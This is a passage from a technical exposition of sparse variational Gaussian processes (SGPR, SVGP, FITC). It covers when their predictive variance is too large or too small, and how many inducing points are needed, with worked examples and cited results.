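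The matrices to invert are only M × M. The slowest step is multiplying k(Z, X) by k(X, Z), which takes order NM² time, and storing k(X, Z) takes order NM memory. Titsias used up to 512 inducing points on the robot-arm data. With 512 points, k(X, Z) takes about 180 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the full covariance matrix, and NM² is about 7,500 times smaller than N³. He did not run 1,024 points on this dataset because doing so required too much computation at the time.

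SGPR still has to process the whole dataset at every training step. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, removed this requirement by not substituting the best q(u) into the bound. Their method, now usually called SVGP, for stochastic variational GP, treats m and S as parameters to be learned. The ELBO is then a sum with one term per observation, minus a single KL term:

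ELBO = Σᵢ [ log N(yᵢ; m_q(xᵢ), σ²) − v_q(xᵢ)/2σ² ] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

Here m_q and v_q are the approximate posterior mean and function variance, and N(yᵢ; m_q(xᵢ), σ²) is the Gaussian density of yᵢ with mean m_q(xᵢ) and variance σ². A small random batch of observations, with its terms scaled up to the size of the full dataset, gives an unbiased estimate of the sum and its gradient. Each step takes on the order of M³ operations for the matrices over the inducing points, plus the batch size times M², regardless of the dataset size N.

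Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence tested this method on the prices of 75,000 apartments in England and Wales, predicting the logarithm of the price from latitude and longitude. They held out 10,000 sales for testing and used 800 inducing points with batches of 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.426, compared with about 0.50 for exact GPs trained on random subsets of 1,000 sales. They also applied the method to flight delays, using 800,000 flights chosen at random from almost 2 million.

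With Z and the hyperparameters fixed, this ELBO has a single maximum in m and S, which gives the same q(u) that SGPR computes directly. If training stops early, S can differ from its optimal value. Even with M = 800, S contains 320,400 distinct entries, all learned from noisy gradients.

Both methods also need k(Z, Z) to be invertible in practice. Inducing points that are close together make it nearly singular, so software adds a tiny number, called jitter, to its diagonal. Titsias showed that the bound computed with jitter is still a valid lower bound. He also showed that adding jitter corresponds to using slightly noisy copies of the function values as inducing variables. More generally, an inducing variable can be any linear function of the process, such as a weighted integral of f.

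### The variance in three parts

To predict at a new input x, the approximation uses the prior conditional for f(x) given u and averages it over q(u). Let w(x) = k(x, Z) k(Z, Z)⁻¹ be the row of weights that the prior puts on u when predicting f(x). The approximate mean is w(x)m, and the approximate function variance is

v_q(x) = k(x, x) − w(x) k(Z, Z) w(x)ᵀ + w(x) S w(x)ᵀ

The starting value k(x, x) is the prior variance. The formula subtracts the variance that would disappear if u were known exactly, then adds some back because u is still uncertain.

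In the two-point example with one inducing point at 0, the best S is 0.0064, and the parts are as follows:

| x | Prior variance | Explained by knowing u | Remaining uncertainty about u | Approximate function variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0064 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.0023 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 1.000 |

At x = 3, the exact function variance is 0.997, so the approximation is nearly correct. Nearer the data, one inducing point is too few for this function, and the approximate variance can be too large or too small.

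The SVGP variance returns to the prior variance far from the inducing points if the kernel is stationary and its covariance decays to zero. As x moves away from all the inducing points, every entry of k(x, Z) goes to zero, and so do the weights w(x). The explained variance and the remaining uncertainty then both go to zero, leaving k(x, x), which is also the upper limit that the exact posterior variance approaches. This holds for any finite m and S, so even a badly trained SVGP model gives the prior variance far enough away. With a periodic kernel, neither the exact nor the approximate posterior returns to the prior variance in this way.

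The relevant distance here is from the inducing points, rather than from the data as in the exact model. If an inducing point is far enough from every training input, its kernel values with them are nearly zero, so the best S leaves the function value there with its prior variance. The variance explained by knowing u and the remaining uncertainty about u then cancel, and v_q stays at the prior level.

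The sum form of the ELBO explains why SVGP behaves the same way once it has converged. The bound penalises v_q only at the training inputs, while the KL term pulls q(u) towards the prior everywhere, so no term in the objective favours low variance where there are no data. Before convergence, however, if training started with a small S, the variance around an inducing point far from the data can stay low until the KL term raises it.

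### Approximating the posterior and changing the model

Before 2009, most inducing-point methods replaced the prior with one that required less computation, then did exact inference with it. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) described these methods in a common form in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*. All of the methods assume that training and test function values are independent given the inducing values u, but they simplify the distributions of the training and test values given u in different ways.

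The simplest inducing-point approximation is the subset of regressors, which makes every function value an exact linear function of u. Its function variance is only w(x)Sw(x)ᵀ, which the table lists in the column for remaining uncertainty about u. At x = 3, this variance is less than 0.000001. The variance is smallest where the model has no information, because each function is a weighted sum of M decaying bumps and approaches zero far from all of them.

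The deterministic training conditional (DTC) keeps the exact conditional for test values and uses the linear function only for training values. This restores the prior variance far from the inducing points. It also makes the covariance between two function values depend on whether their inputs are in the training or test set, so DTC does not correspond exactly to a GP.

DTC and SGPR give identical predictions for the same inducing points and hyperparameters, but they maximise different objectives during training. DTC maximises log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I), which is the SGPR bound without its trace term. In the two-point example, this objective was −2.31, which exceeded the exact value. When Titsias repeated his one-dimensional experiment with only 20 observations, the DTC objective led to a mean curve that passed through the training points, while SGPR again matched the exact GP.

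The fully independent training conditional, or FITC, gives each training value back the variance that DTC ignores, but treats these leftovers as independent of one another. The prior covariance of the training values becomes Q plus the diagonal of K − Q. This is equivalent to the DTC model with a noise variance that changes with the input,

σ² + k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − w(xᵢ) k(Z, Z) w(xᵢ)ᵀ,

so observations that u explains poorly count for less. The FITC variance has the same three parts, but with a different S. In the two-point example S is 0.129 instead of 0.0064, because the noise variance at each observation goes up from 0.01 to 0.23. Far from the inducing points, FITC also returns to the prior variance.

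In DTC and FITC, the inducing points are parameters of the prior, so moving them to raise the marginal likelihood changes the model to fit the data and may not bring it closer to the original one. In SGPR, they are parameters only of the approximate posterior q, so with the hyperparameters fixed, moving them to raise the ELBO always brings q closer to the exact posterior.

Titsias tested this on 455 training cases of Boston house prices, fixing the hyperparameters at the exact GP's values and optimising only the inducing points. As he increased their number, only SGPR converged to the exact predictions, and it was close with about 200 points. DTC and FITC ended up with different predictions even when they started with an inducing point at every training input, where both reproduce the exact posterior. Optimisation moved the points away from those inputs to positions that gave a higher objective.

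However, an approximation that is further from the exact posterior can predict better. On three larger datasets, Titsias found that FITC almost always had the best negative log-likelihood on test data, and on one of them it clearly beat the exact GP. He attributed this to FITC's input-dependent noise, which the exact model does not have. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) also describes FITC's predictive distribution as more accurate than SGPR's, because SGPR has the same solution as DTC, which treats the training values as fixed once u is known. *Understanding and Comparing Scalable Gaussian Process Regression for Big Data* (2018) similarly states that FITC's prior is closer to the original than DTC's because FITC keeps part of the uncertainty that DTC drops.

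Secondmind's *Sparse GPs*, a company blog post, argues that a better score from FITC is a problem for the user, because the kernel may be a good choice or the approximation may be hiding a bad one. If FITC does badly, the user cannot tell whether to change the kernel or add inducing points. Someone who wants input-dependent noise can put it in the model explicitly and then approximate that model's posterior. This seems better when the variance is meant as a warning, because the user can then trace a change in the variance to an assumption that someone chose.

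### A KL divergence between whole processes

The ELBO derivation above compares distributions over f and u only, but predictions are usually needed at other inputs. *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* (Matthews, Hensman and colleagues, 2016) proved that SGPR minimises the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors over the entire function, including its values in regions with no training data.

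The argument is easiest with a finite number of extra inputs, whose function values are f*. Given f and u, the exact and approximate posteriors both give f* the prior conditional distribution p(f*|f, u). This holds for the exact posterior because y depends only on f and the noise, and for the approximation because of how q extends to new inputs. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities. Both densities contain the factor p(f*|f, u), which cancels, so adding the extra inputs leaves the divergence unchanged.

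Functions on a continuous space have infinitely many values, and a density over all of them does not exist in the usual sense. Matthews and colleagues instead define the ratio between the two distributions with measure theory, comparing each of them with the prior. The result is

KL(approximate process ‖ exact process) = KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)) − E[log p(y|f)] + log p(y)

The right-hand side is log p(y) minus the ELBO, which is the same gap as before.

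Matthews and colleagues also corrected Titsias's justification for the method. Titsias had argued that moving the inducing points is safe because adding the inducing variables u leaves the model for f and y unchanged. Matthews and colleagues showed that this is not enough in general. The divergence for the enlarged model equals the divergence for the original function plus a term that compares the approximate and exact distributions of u given the function. That term could change as the inducing points move, but it is zero when the whole function determines u, as it does when u consists of function values or weighted integrals of f.

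The approximation has no separate source of error in unexplored regions, because it uses the exact conditional p(f*|f, u). Any error at an untrained input comes from an error in the joint distribution of f and u. The divergence between two processes is at least as large as the divergence between their predictions at any single input, so a small value would guarantee good predictions everywhere. But the divergence between the processes is usually unknown, because it depends on log p(y), and it can be too large to guarantee much, as in the two-point example, where it was 20.33.

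### Classification and other likelihoods

The general form of the ELBO, E[log p(y|f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)), does not require Gaussian noise. In *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014) applied it to classification by passing f(x) through a function that turns it into a probability. Each label depends on the function value at a single input, so the expected log-likelihood splits into N one-dimensional integrals, which can be computed with Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard numerical method. The model can still be trained in small batches.

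The exact posterior over u is no longer Gaussian, so a Gaussian q(u) is an approximation even with an inducing point at every training input. The best S has no closed form and now depends on the labels. The three-part variance formula still applies to f(x). Far from the inducing points, the mean returns to zero and the variance to its prior value. With two classes and a symmetric function such as the cumulative Gaussian, the predicted probability there is 0.5, whereas a ReLU classifier gives one class a probability close to 1.

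## Where the approximation makes the variance too large or too small

SGPR and SVGP return to the prior variance far from every inducing point. Nearer the inducing points, their variance can be larger or smaller than the exact posterior variance. A model with one observation and one inducing point can show both errors. The calculations below use the same hyperparameters for the exact and approximate posteriors, so any difference comes from the approximation.

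### One observation and one inducing point

Take a kernel with signal variance 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and one observation y at an input x₁. Place one inducing point at z, where the function value u has prior correlation 0.5 with f(x₁). For a squared exponential kernel, this means that z is about 1.18 lengthscales from x₁. At the inducing point, the two variances are

SGPR: 1 / (1 + 0.5²/0.01) = 1/26 ≈ 0.038

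exact: 1 − 0.5²/1.01 ≈ 0.75

At the observation they are

SGPR: 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.038 ≈ 0.76

exact: 1 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.01

SGPR therefore ranks the two inputs by uncertainty in the wrong order. A user who flags every prediction with a function variance above 0.5 would flag the input with a measurement and accept the one without.

More data at x₁ make the error in the variance at z worse. With 100 observations there, the SGPR variance at z falls to 0.0004, while the exact variance stays at 0.75 because even knowing f(x₁) exactly would remove only a quarter of the prior variance at z.

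The mean at z is also wrong. With one observation, y, the SGPR mean is 1.92y and the exact posterior mean is 0.50y. If y = 1, the SGPR 95% interval for the function at z runs from 1.54 to 2.31, and the exact interval runs from −1.21 to 2.20. Averaged over functions and noise drawn from the model, the squared error of the SGPR mean at z is 2.8, which is 73 times the variance SGPR gives, and the SGPR 95% interval contains the true value only 18% of the time. Predicting zero regardless of the data would give an average squared error of 1. At the observation, the SGPR mean is 0.96y, close to the exact 0.99y, so a plot of the fit against the data would look fine.

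### What the approximation leaves out

Under the prior, f(x₁) = 0.5u + r, where r is independent of u and has variance 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The observation is therefore

y = 0.5u + r + ε.

The best q(u) in SGPR is the exact posterior for a model without r, in which y = 0.5u + ε. In that model, 2y measures u with noise variance 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, compared with 0.76/0.25 = 3.04 in the full model. Repeated measurements make the difference larger, because r is the same in every measurement and does not average out.

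Titsias motivated the form q(f, u) = p(f|u)q(u) by the case in which u is a sufficient statistic for f, meaning that u contains all the information in f about other function values. He added that this is unlikely in practice. Here u accounts for only a quarter of the variance of f(x₁). Under the exact posterior, the mean of f(x₁) given u is about 0.987y + 0.007u, so it hardly depends on u. SGPR keeps the prior conditional mean, 0.5u, so it can fit the observation only by moving u to about 2y.

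Maximizing the ELBO does not correct the variance of u. Each unit of variance in u adds 0.25 to the variance at x₁, and the expected log-likelihood falls by 50 nats (units of natural-log probability) for each unit of variance there. Raising S from 0.038 to the exact value of 0.75 would lower the ELBO by 7.8 nats.

The missing variance of r appears in the trace term, where it lowers the bound by 0.75/(2 × 0.01) = 37.5 nats. But this term does not depend on q(u), so it cannot increase S and can only push the inducing point towards a better position. If the optimiser can move z onto x₁, the trace term falls to zero and SGPR becomes exact.

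That correction can't happen if the user has fixed the inducing points, and it isn't enough if there are too few of them to cover the data. The gradient can also vanish when an inducing point is far from the data. For a squared exponential kernel, the trace term improves at a rate of 29 nats per lengthscale when the inducing point z is 1.18 lengthscales from the data point x₁, but at less than 10⁻⁸ when z is 5 lengthscales away.

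FITC counts r as extra noise, so it gives the observation a noise variance of 0.76 and z a variance of 0.76/1.01 ≈ 0.75, which matches the exact value. With 100 observations at x₁, however, the FITC variance at z falls to 0.03, well below the exact value, because FITC treats the extra noise as independent across observations, even at a shared input. FITC also gives a function variance of 0.94 for a new prediction at x₁ after one observation, which is further from the exact 0.01 than the SGPR value.

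Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, give another way to understand the low variance at z. For an exact GP, the total predictive variance at a new input equals the largest squared error that the posterior mean can make there, over all data-generating functions up to a fixed size. The kernel plus the noise defines that size. For SVGP with the best q(u), they cite a theorem that splits the total variance into two worst-case errors:

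- the error of the approximate mean, over functions that the approximate kernel Q can produce
- the error from predicting f(x) using only the function values at the inducing points

At an inducing point, f(x) is one of the inducing values, so predicting it from those values has zero error. In the example, apart from noise, Q can produce only multiples of a single bump centred at z, so one measurement on the side of the bump is enough to estimate its height. The SGPR variance at z would be correct if the true function had to be such a bump, but it is too small under the original GP prior, which allows many other functions.

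### How far the error reaches

The distance between z and the observations determines how large the error is. For a squared exponential kernel and the same noise variance, the function variances at the inducing point are:

| Distance in lengthscales | SGPR, 1 observation | SGPR, 100 observations | Exact, 1 observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
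| 1 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 100 observations, the exact variance differs from the values in the last column by at most 0.01. The overconfidence is therefore greatest at intermediate distances, where the inducing point is close enough for the data to affect u but too far away for u to represent them well.

With N observations at the same input, the SGPR variance at z is half the prior variance when z is √(log(N/σ²)) lengthscales from that input. For σ² = 0.01, this distance is 2.1 lengthscales for one observation, 3.0 for a hundred and 4.3 for a million, so the affected region grows slowly as data are added.

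Omitting r matters less when the noise is high. If the noise variance is 1, one observation 1.18 lengthscales from z gives a variance at z of 0.80 under SGPR and 0.88 under the exact posterior. But a hundred such observations at the same input contain as much information about f(x₁) as one with noise variance 0.01, so the SGPR variance is again 0.038.

An inducing point in an empty region does no harm if other inducing points represent the data well. Adding a second inducing point 0.1 lengthscales from the observation, on the side away from z, raises the SGPR variance at z from 0.038 to 0.751, close to the exact value of 0.752. The variance was too small because the observation was poorly represented, and the second inducing point removes almost all of the observation's unexplained variance.

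### Four cases

The example already contains an input with data but no inducing point, and one with an inducing point but no data. Adding a distant observation with an inducing point directly on it gives an input with both, and an input far from all data and inducing points gives the case with neither.

| Nearby | SGPR variance | Exact variance | Effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and an inducing point | 0.01 | 0.01 | Correctly silent |
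| Data only | 0.76 | 0.01 | False alarm |
| An inducing point only | 0.038 | 0.75 | Missed alarm |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct alarm |

The approximation makes the variance at an input too small only when the inducing points do not adequately cover the data within a few lengthscales of it. The variance can be too large without that condition, because the approximation leaves in place any prior variance at the input that the inducing points cannot explain, however many observations there are.

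The signs of these errors are not peculiar to the numbers in the example. For SGPR with the best q(u), the variance at any inducing point z is

k(z, z) − k(z, X)(Q + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, z).

This is the exact formula with Q in place of K. The difference K − Q is a covariance matrix, so it has no negative eigenvalues, and replacing K with Q can only increase the term that the formula subtracts. At an inducing point, the SGPR variance therefore never exceeds the exact variance.

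At the training inputs, the sum of the SGPR function variances is never below the sum of the exact ones. Each sum equals the total prior variance minus the sum of λ²/(λ + σ²) over the eigenvalues λ of a matrix, which is Q for SGPR and K for the exact posterior. Each subtracted term increases with λ, and the ordered eigenvalues of Q never exceed those of K. SGPR can still give too little variance at an individual training input, for instance when an inducing point coincides with it but its neighbours have poor coverage.

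The data-only error is easier to find because users know where the training inputs are. They can compute the unexplained prior variance k(x, x) − w(x)k(Z, Z)w(x)ᵀ at each training input, which takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the SGPR bound. If it is large compared with σ², predictions there will have excess variance, and predictions at nearby inducing points may have too little. Small values at individual inputs do not fully guarantee an accurate variance, because many small omissions can add up.

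### Optimal and unconverged q(u)

The low variance at z in the example is the value at the optimum, so training SVGP for longer will not correct it. If S starts at the prior value of 1, training lowers it past the exact value of 0.75 towards 0.038. Stopping early could therefore give a more accurate variance at z by accident.

Low variance left over from a small initial S disappears with more training. With Gaussian noise, a user can distinguish this problem from error caused by the inducing points by computing the best S from the SGPR formula, keeping the SVGP model's inducing points and hyperparameters. This takes one pass through the data. Any gap between the learned S and the best S comes from optimisation, and more training should close it. If the posterior computed with the best S still differs from the exact posterior, closing that gap requires more inducing points or better positions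 for them.

Restricting S can introduce another error. Some implementations save memory by making S diagonal, which treats the inducing values as independent. If two inducing values have a correlation of 0.9 under the best full S, the best diagonal S gives each of them only 19% of the variance it has under the full S, and training for longer does not correct this error either.

### Inducing points away from the data

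Wenger and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the inducing-point-only case. They fitted an exact GP, SVGP and two versions of their own method to the same data, choosing each model's hyperparameters by its own training procedure. SVGP had almost no function variance near an inducing point in a region with little data, and it treated nearly all deviations from its mean as observation noise.

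One explanation is that SVGP treats the inducing variables u as "virtual observations", which makes it overconfident at inducing points that are not close to training data. This description is useful but can mislead, because an inducing point far enough from all the data keeps its prior variance. The overconfidence comes from real observations, which the approximation treats as much more precise measurements of u than they are.

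The one-dimensional example also does not isolate the effect of the approximation, because the hyperparameters were not held fixed. SVGP learned its own noise variance and lengthscale, and either can change the function variance. None of the methods, including the exact GP, recovered the process that generated the data.

In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues varied the number of input dimensions from 1 to 25. For each number of dimensions, they drew 500 training inputs uniformly at random and generated the targets from a GP with a Matérn-3/2 kernel, which produces rougher functions than a squared exponential. They trained SVGP with 64 inducing points for 300 epochs (passes through the data), learning the inducing points' positions, q(u) and the hyperparameters together.

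The learned inducing points were closer to the data than uniformly random points would have been, but their average distance from the nearest training input, measured in SVGP's learned lengthscales, increased with the dimension. The function variance at the inducing points was already a very small share of the total predictive variance in four dimensions.

The distance result fits the mechanism well, but the variance result is harder to interpret. The share v/(v + σ²) can be low because v is too small or because the learned σ² is too large. If v = 0.1, the share is 91% with a noise variance of 0.01 and 9% with a noise variance of 1. Wenger and colleagues compared SVGP with an exact GP that had the data-generating hyperparameters, so their comparison combines both effects. They conclude that SVGP has too little function variance and inflates the noise to compensate. Comparing SVGP with an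 exact GP that uses SVGP's learned hyperparameters would separate the two effects.

Optimisation can place inducing points away from the data because a point between several observations can represent them better than a point on one of them. With 64 inducing points for 500 observations, each has to represent about eight observations. In seven or more dimensions, eight inputs can all be equally far from one another, for example with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair under a squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the data are drawn from this model, a single inducing point at the centre of the eight inputs gives an ELBO about 80 nats higher, on average, than one placed on an observation.

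The centre is 1.1 lengthscales from every observation. Its variance is 0.004 under SGPR and 0.14 under the exact posterior. The optimiser's solution is the better of the two approximations by KL divergence, but it places the inducing point at the centre, where the variance is about 33 times too small. In low dimensions, 64 inducing points can cover 500 observations much more easily, so this compromise is less often necessary.

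### Features that leave too much variance

In *Spherical Inducing Features for Orthogonally-Decoupled Gaussian Processes*, Tiao, Dutordoir and Picheny (2023) studied inducing variables whose covariances with f(x) have the same form as the hidden units of a neural network. This makes the approximate mean a weighted sum of such units, which can give it a more flexible shape. However, Tiao and colleagues found that the variance was typically less accurate and tended to be too large.

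The construction maps inputs onto a sphere and expands both the kernel and the hidden units in spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The harmonics are grouped into levels, from smooth to rapidly varying. For the Matérn-5/2 kernel, the hidden units had zero coefficients at several levels where the kernel's coefficients were nonzero.

The inducing variables cannot explain any prior variance at the missing levels, however much data there is. For example, if those levels account for a fifth of the prior variance on the sphere, the approximate function variance can never fall below a fifth of its prior value. The effect is the same as in the data-only case, but it covers the whole input space. These inducing variables have no single location, so the variance is too large even though no input is far from an inducing point.

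The mismatch depends on which kernel is combined with which hidden unit. The arc-cosine kernel, which comes from infinitely wide ReLU networks, did not have these missing levels. But even with that kernel, cutting off the expansion at a finite level can make the mean too smooth and the variance too large.

Tiao and colleagues separated these effects on a small one-dimensional dataset. With 8 levels, none of the combinations fitted tightly. Using 16 levels clearly improved the arc-cosine kernel with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, but made no visible difference to the others, so the Matérn kernel still gave excess variance. Training with 16 levels ran at roughly half the speed.

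They had more success adding a second set of inducing variables, called orthogonal inducing variables, which represent only the part of f that the original set leaves unexplained. Adding eight of these to the 8-level model took about as much computation as doubling the number of levels and improved the fit considerably, especially with the Matérn kernel. In their plots of the separate variance terms, the unexplained prior variance was still large, but the new variables subtracted much of it.

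A larger test used one million flights from a dataset of US airline delays, with a third held out. Increasing the number of ordinary inducing points from 500 to 1,000 improved the predictions significantly. Adding 500 softplus features had virtually no effect, but adding 500 orthogonal inducing variables instead made the predictions comparable to those from ordinary inducing points. One would expect this if the original features could not represent part of the function. However, the test measured prediction error and negative log predictive density, which do not measure the excess function variance directly.

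Another approach changes the distribution of the training values given u. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, no longer require this distribution to match the prior conditional p(f|u). At training input n, let dₙ be the variance that u leaves unexplained. They multiply it by

σ² / (dₙ + σ²),

which is the best factor for Gaussian noise. The penalty in the bound changes from dₙ/2σ² to ½ log(1 + dₙ/σ²).

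In the one-observation example, this reduces the unexplained variance at x₁ from 0.75 to 0.0099. The total function variance there falls from 0.76 to 0.02, close to the exact 0.01, and the penalty falls from 37.5 nats to 2.2. The variance at z is still 0.038, because the method keeps the prior mean of f given u, and the best q(u) has the same formula as before. Bui and colleagues also derive a version with an unrestricted covariance for f given u, which requires as much computation as exact inference but has the same formula for q(u).

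The lower variance at training inputs also disappears in the version they recommend for prediction. Computing the full correction at a new input requires an N × N matrix, so they omit it. On three small datasets, leaving it out had almost no effect on the error or the test log-likelihood. On the largest, with 8,192 cases, it reduced prediction time from 21 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

Bui and colleagues state that the later improvements in their regression and classification experiments come from better hyperparameters and a different q(u). For regression with fixed hyperparameters and inducing points, the simplified variance equals SGPR's, so x₁ gets 0.76 again. The similar test scores are only weak evidence that the correction is unnecessary for warnings, because the held-out cases resemble the training data.

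### Does variational inference always underestimate variance?

Variational inference is often said to underestimate variance. Wenger and colleagues write that methods with more general inducing variables are usually prone to underestimating uncertainty in the same way as SGPR and SVGP, but Tiao and colleagues found that one such family overestimates it.

A common form of variational inference approximates correlated quantities by independent ones, which makes their variances too small. Suppose two Gaussian quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The independent Gaussian approximation with the smallest KL divergence from the approximation to the target gives each a variance of 0.19. This divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the target has little. An independent approximation with the full variances would put too much there, so the best one is narrower.

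SGPR instead links f and u through the prior conditional p(f|u), which the data cannot narrow. The KL divergence still penalises excess variance, as the 37.5 nats in the example show, but the approximation cannot reduce that variance when the inducing points are fixed.

The method used by Tiao and colleagues again assumes independence in the approximate posterior, this time between the original and orthogonal inducing variables. In the one-observation example, adding an orthogonal variable at x₁ corrects the mean at z to the exact 0.50y and lowers the variance at x₁, which was too large, to 0.02. The variance at z remains much too small, at 0.038. The observation constrains the sum 0.5u + r, so u and r have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior, and ignoring this correlation makes u seem much better known than it is.

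SGPR also never underestimates overall uncertainty, if this is measured by the determinant of the joint covariance of f and u. SGPR's determinant is the exact one multiplied by det(K + σ²I)/det(Q + σ²I), which is never less than 1 and is 3.9 in the example. This comparison requires u to leave some variance unexplained in every direction, so that neither determinant is zero.

Multiplying all the variances by the same constant cannot correct them, because some are too small and others are too large. In the example, the SGPR variance at z would have to increase by a factor of about 20, while the variance at x₁ would have to fall by a factor of about 77.

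## How many inducing variables are enough

Adding inducing variables corrects the SGPR variance, which no constant factor can do. With an inducing point at every training input, SGPR is exact but saves no computation. It is useful only if its variance can stay close to the exact one with M well below N.

### From KL divergence to variance

Burt and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors guarantees an accurate variance. Let v and m be the exact function variance and mean, and v_q and m_q the approximate ones. If twice the divergence is at most γ, and γ is at most 1/5, then at every input x

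|v_q(x)/v(x) − 1| < √(3γ)

|m_q(x) − m(x)| ≤ √(γ v(x))

| KL divergence (nats) | Limit on the variance error | Limit on the mean error, in exact standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 8% | 0.04 |

These limits hold in unexplored regions too, because the divergence covers the whole function. If the exact variance in a gap between the data is 0.9 and the divergence is 0.001 nats, the approximate variance there lies between 0.83 and 0.97.

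The approximate and exact posteriors being compared must have the same hyperparameters. If training on the ELBO selects a different lengthscale than exact training would, the divergence can be tiny even though the variance is far from that of an exactly trained GP.

The result does not apply above 0.1 nats, and a divergence of a few nats allows large errors in the variance. At 1 nat, one of two Gaussians with the same mean can have only 5% of the other's variance, and at 3 nats it can have less than a thousandth. In the example with one observation and one inducing point, where the variance at the inducing point was about 20 times too small, the divergence is about 38 nats for y = 1.

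The divergence can be large even when the variance at a particular input is accurate, because tiny errors at a million training inputs can add up to many nats.

### Why M can grow slowly

Let t = tr(K − Q) be the total prior variance that the inducing variables leave unexplained at the training inputs. Burt and colleagues show that if the observations come from the model and the user chose the inducing variables without looking at the observations, the average divergence lies between t/(2σ²) and t/σ². A small t therefore guarantees a small average divergence.

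Since Q has rank at most M, t is at least the sum of the N − M smallest eigenvalues of K. The inducing variables reach this minimum if they are weighted sums of the training function values, with the M leading eigenvectors of K as the weights. The required M then depends on how fast the eigenvalues of K decrease.

For a squared exponential kernel and Gaussian inputs in one dimension, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix decrease geometrically. With N data points and signal variance 1, the m-th eigenvalue is roughly N(1 − B)B^(m−1), where B is between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the lengthscale shrinks relative to the spread of the inputs. With M inducing variables, the unexplained variance t is then about N·B^M. Keeping t the same with ten times as much data takes only a fixed number of extra inducing variables, so M needs to grow only like log N.

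In D dimensions, each eigenvalue is a product of D one-dimensional eigenvalues. The number of products above a given threshold grows like the D-th power of the number in one dimension, so M of order (log N)^D is enough.

This rate leaves out constants, which depend on the hyperparameters. The table compares it with explicit counts for N = 1,000,000, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. Each count is the number of eigenvector variables that keeps the average divergence below 0.01 nats, calculated by summing the eigenvalues.

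| Input dimensions | (log N)^D | M, lengthscale equal to the inputs' standard deviation | M, lengthscale a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 24 | 231 |
| 2 | 190 | 380 | 35,000 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 480,000 | no bound below N |

With five inputs and the longer lengthscale, M is nearly half of N, and NM² is about a quarter of N³. Real datasets can need fewer inducing variables than their number of inputs suggests. Burt and colleagues point out that training often gives irrelevant inputs very long lengthscales, which effectively removes them. If the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the number of inducing variables needed also depends on that lower dimension, not on the number of inputs.

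Better placement cannot avoid the growth with dimension. For the same kernel and independent Gaussian inputs, Burt and colleagues prove that if M grows more slowly than (log N)^D, the divergence grows almost in proportion to N. This holds with high probability for any observations and any choice of inducing variables. Their proof uses the fact that the divergence is always at least

½ Σ [λₘ/σ² − log(1 + λₘ/σ²)],

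where the sum is over the N − M smallest eigenvalues λₘ of K. If all the training inputs are many lengthscales apart, K is close to the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is close to 1. With a noise variance of 0.01, each inducing variable short of N then adds at least 48 nats.

Rougher functions need more inducing variables. The mth eigenvalue of a Matérn kernel decreases only as a power of m, so M has to grow as a power of N. Burt and colleagues show that in one dimension, if the observations come from the model, M of order N^(1/4) is enough for the Matérn-5/2 kernel and N^(1/2) for the rougher Matérn-3/2. For a million observations, that is about 32 and 1,000, ignoring constants. If the observations aren't assumed to come from the model, their best bounds rise to N^(1/3) log N and N^(1/2) log N, or about 1,400 and 14,000. With five or more inputs, their bounds for Matérn-5/2 are no better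 than M = N.

The lower bounds for these kernels are much weaker. For Matérn-5/2 in one dimension, the lower bound is about N^0.08, which is roughly 3 for a million observations. Burt and colleagues expect that a better proof could raise it significantly, so for now the theory gives little indication of how many inducing variables a Matérn kernel needs.

### Placing the inducing points

Computing the leading eigenvectors of K takes too long on a large dataset, so Burt and colleagues analyse ways to pick inducing points from the training inputs. A determinantal point process draws a set of M inputs with probability proportional to the determinant of their kernel matrix. For two inputs with correlation 0.9, the determinant is 0.19, compared with 1 for two uncorrelated inputs, so the sampler tends to spread the points out. On average, the resulting t is at most M + 1 times its smallest possible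 value. But drawing the sample takes longer than fitting SGPR, with a running time of order NM³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Ridge leverage score sampling selects training inputs with probability proportional to an estimate of their posterior variance. It takes only order NM² time but needs more points by a logarithmic factor. A simpler greedy method repeatedly adds the training input with the largest unexplained prior variance, and also takes order NM² time. Burt and colleagues use it to initialise their determinantal sampler.

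The upper bounds still hold if users then move the points by gradient ascent on the ELBO, with the hyperparameters fixed.

If the variance is meant as a warning, though, it makes sense to leave the inducing points on training inputs, because SGPR can then understate the exact variance at x by at most σ²|w(x)|², where w(x) is the row of weights that predicts f(x) from the inducing values. The SGPR variance is at least the variance that would remain if the function values at the inducing points were known exactly. The exact posterior has at least one noisy observation at each of those M points, so its variance is at most the variance that would remain given only those M observations. These two limits differ by at most σ²|w(x)|².

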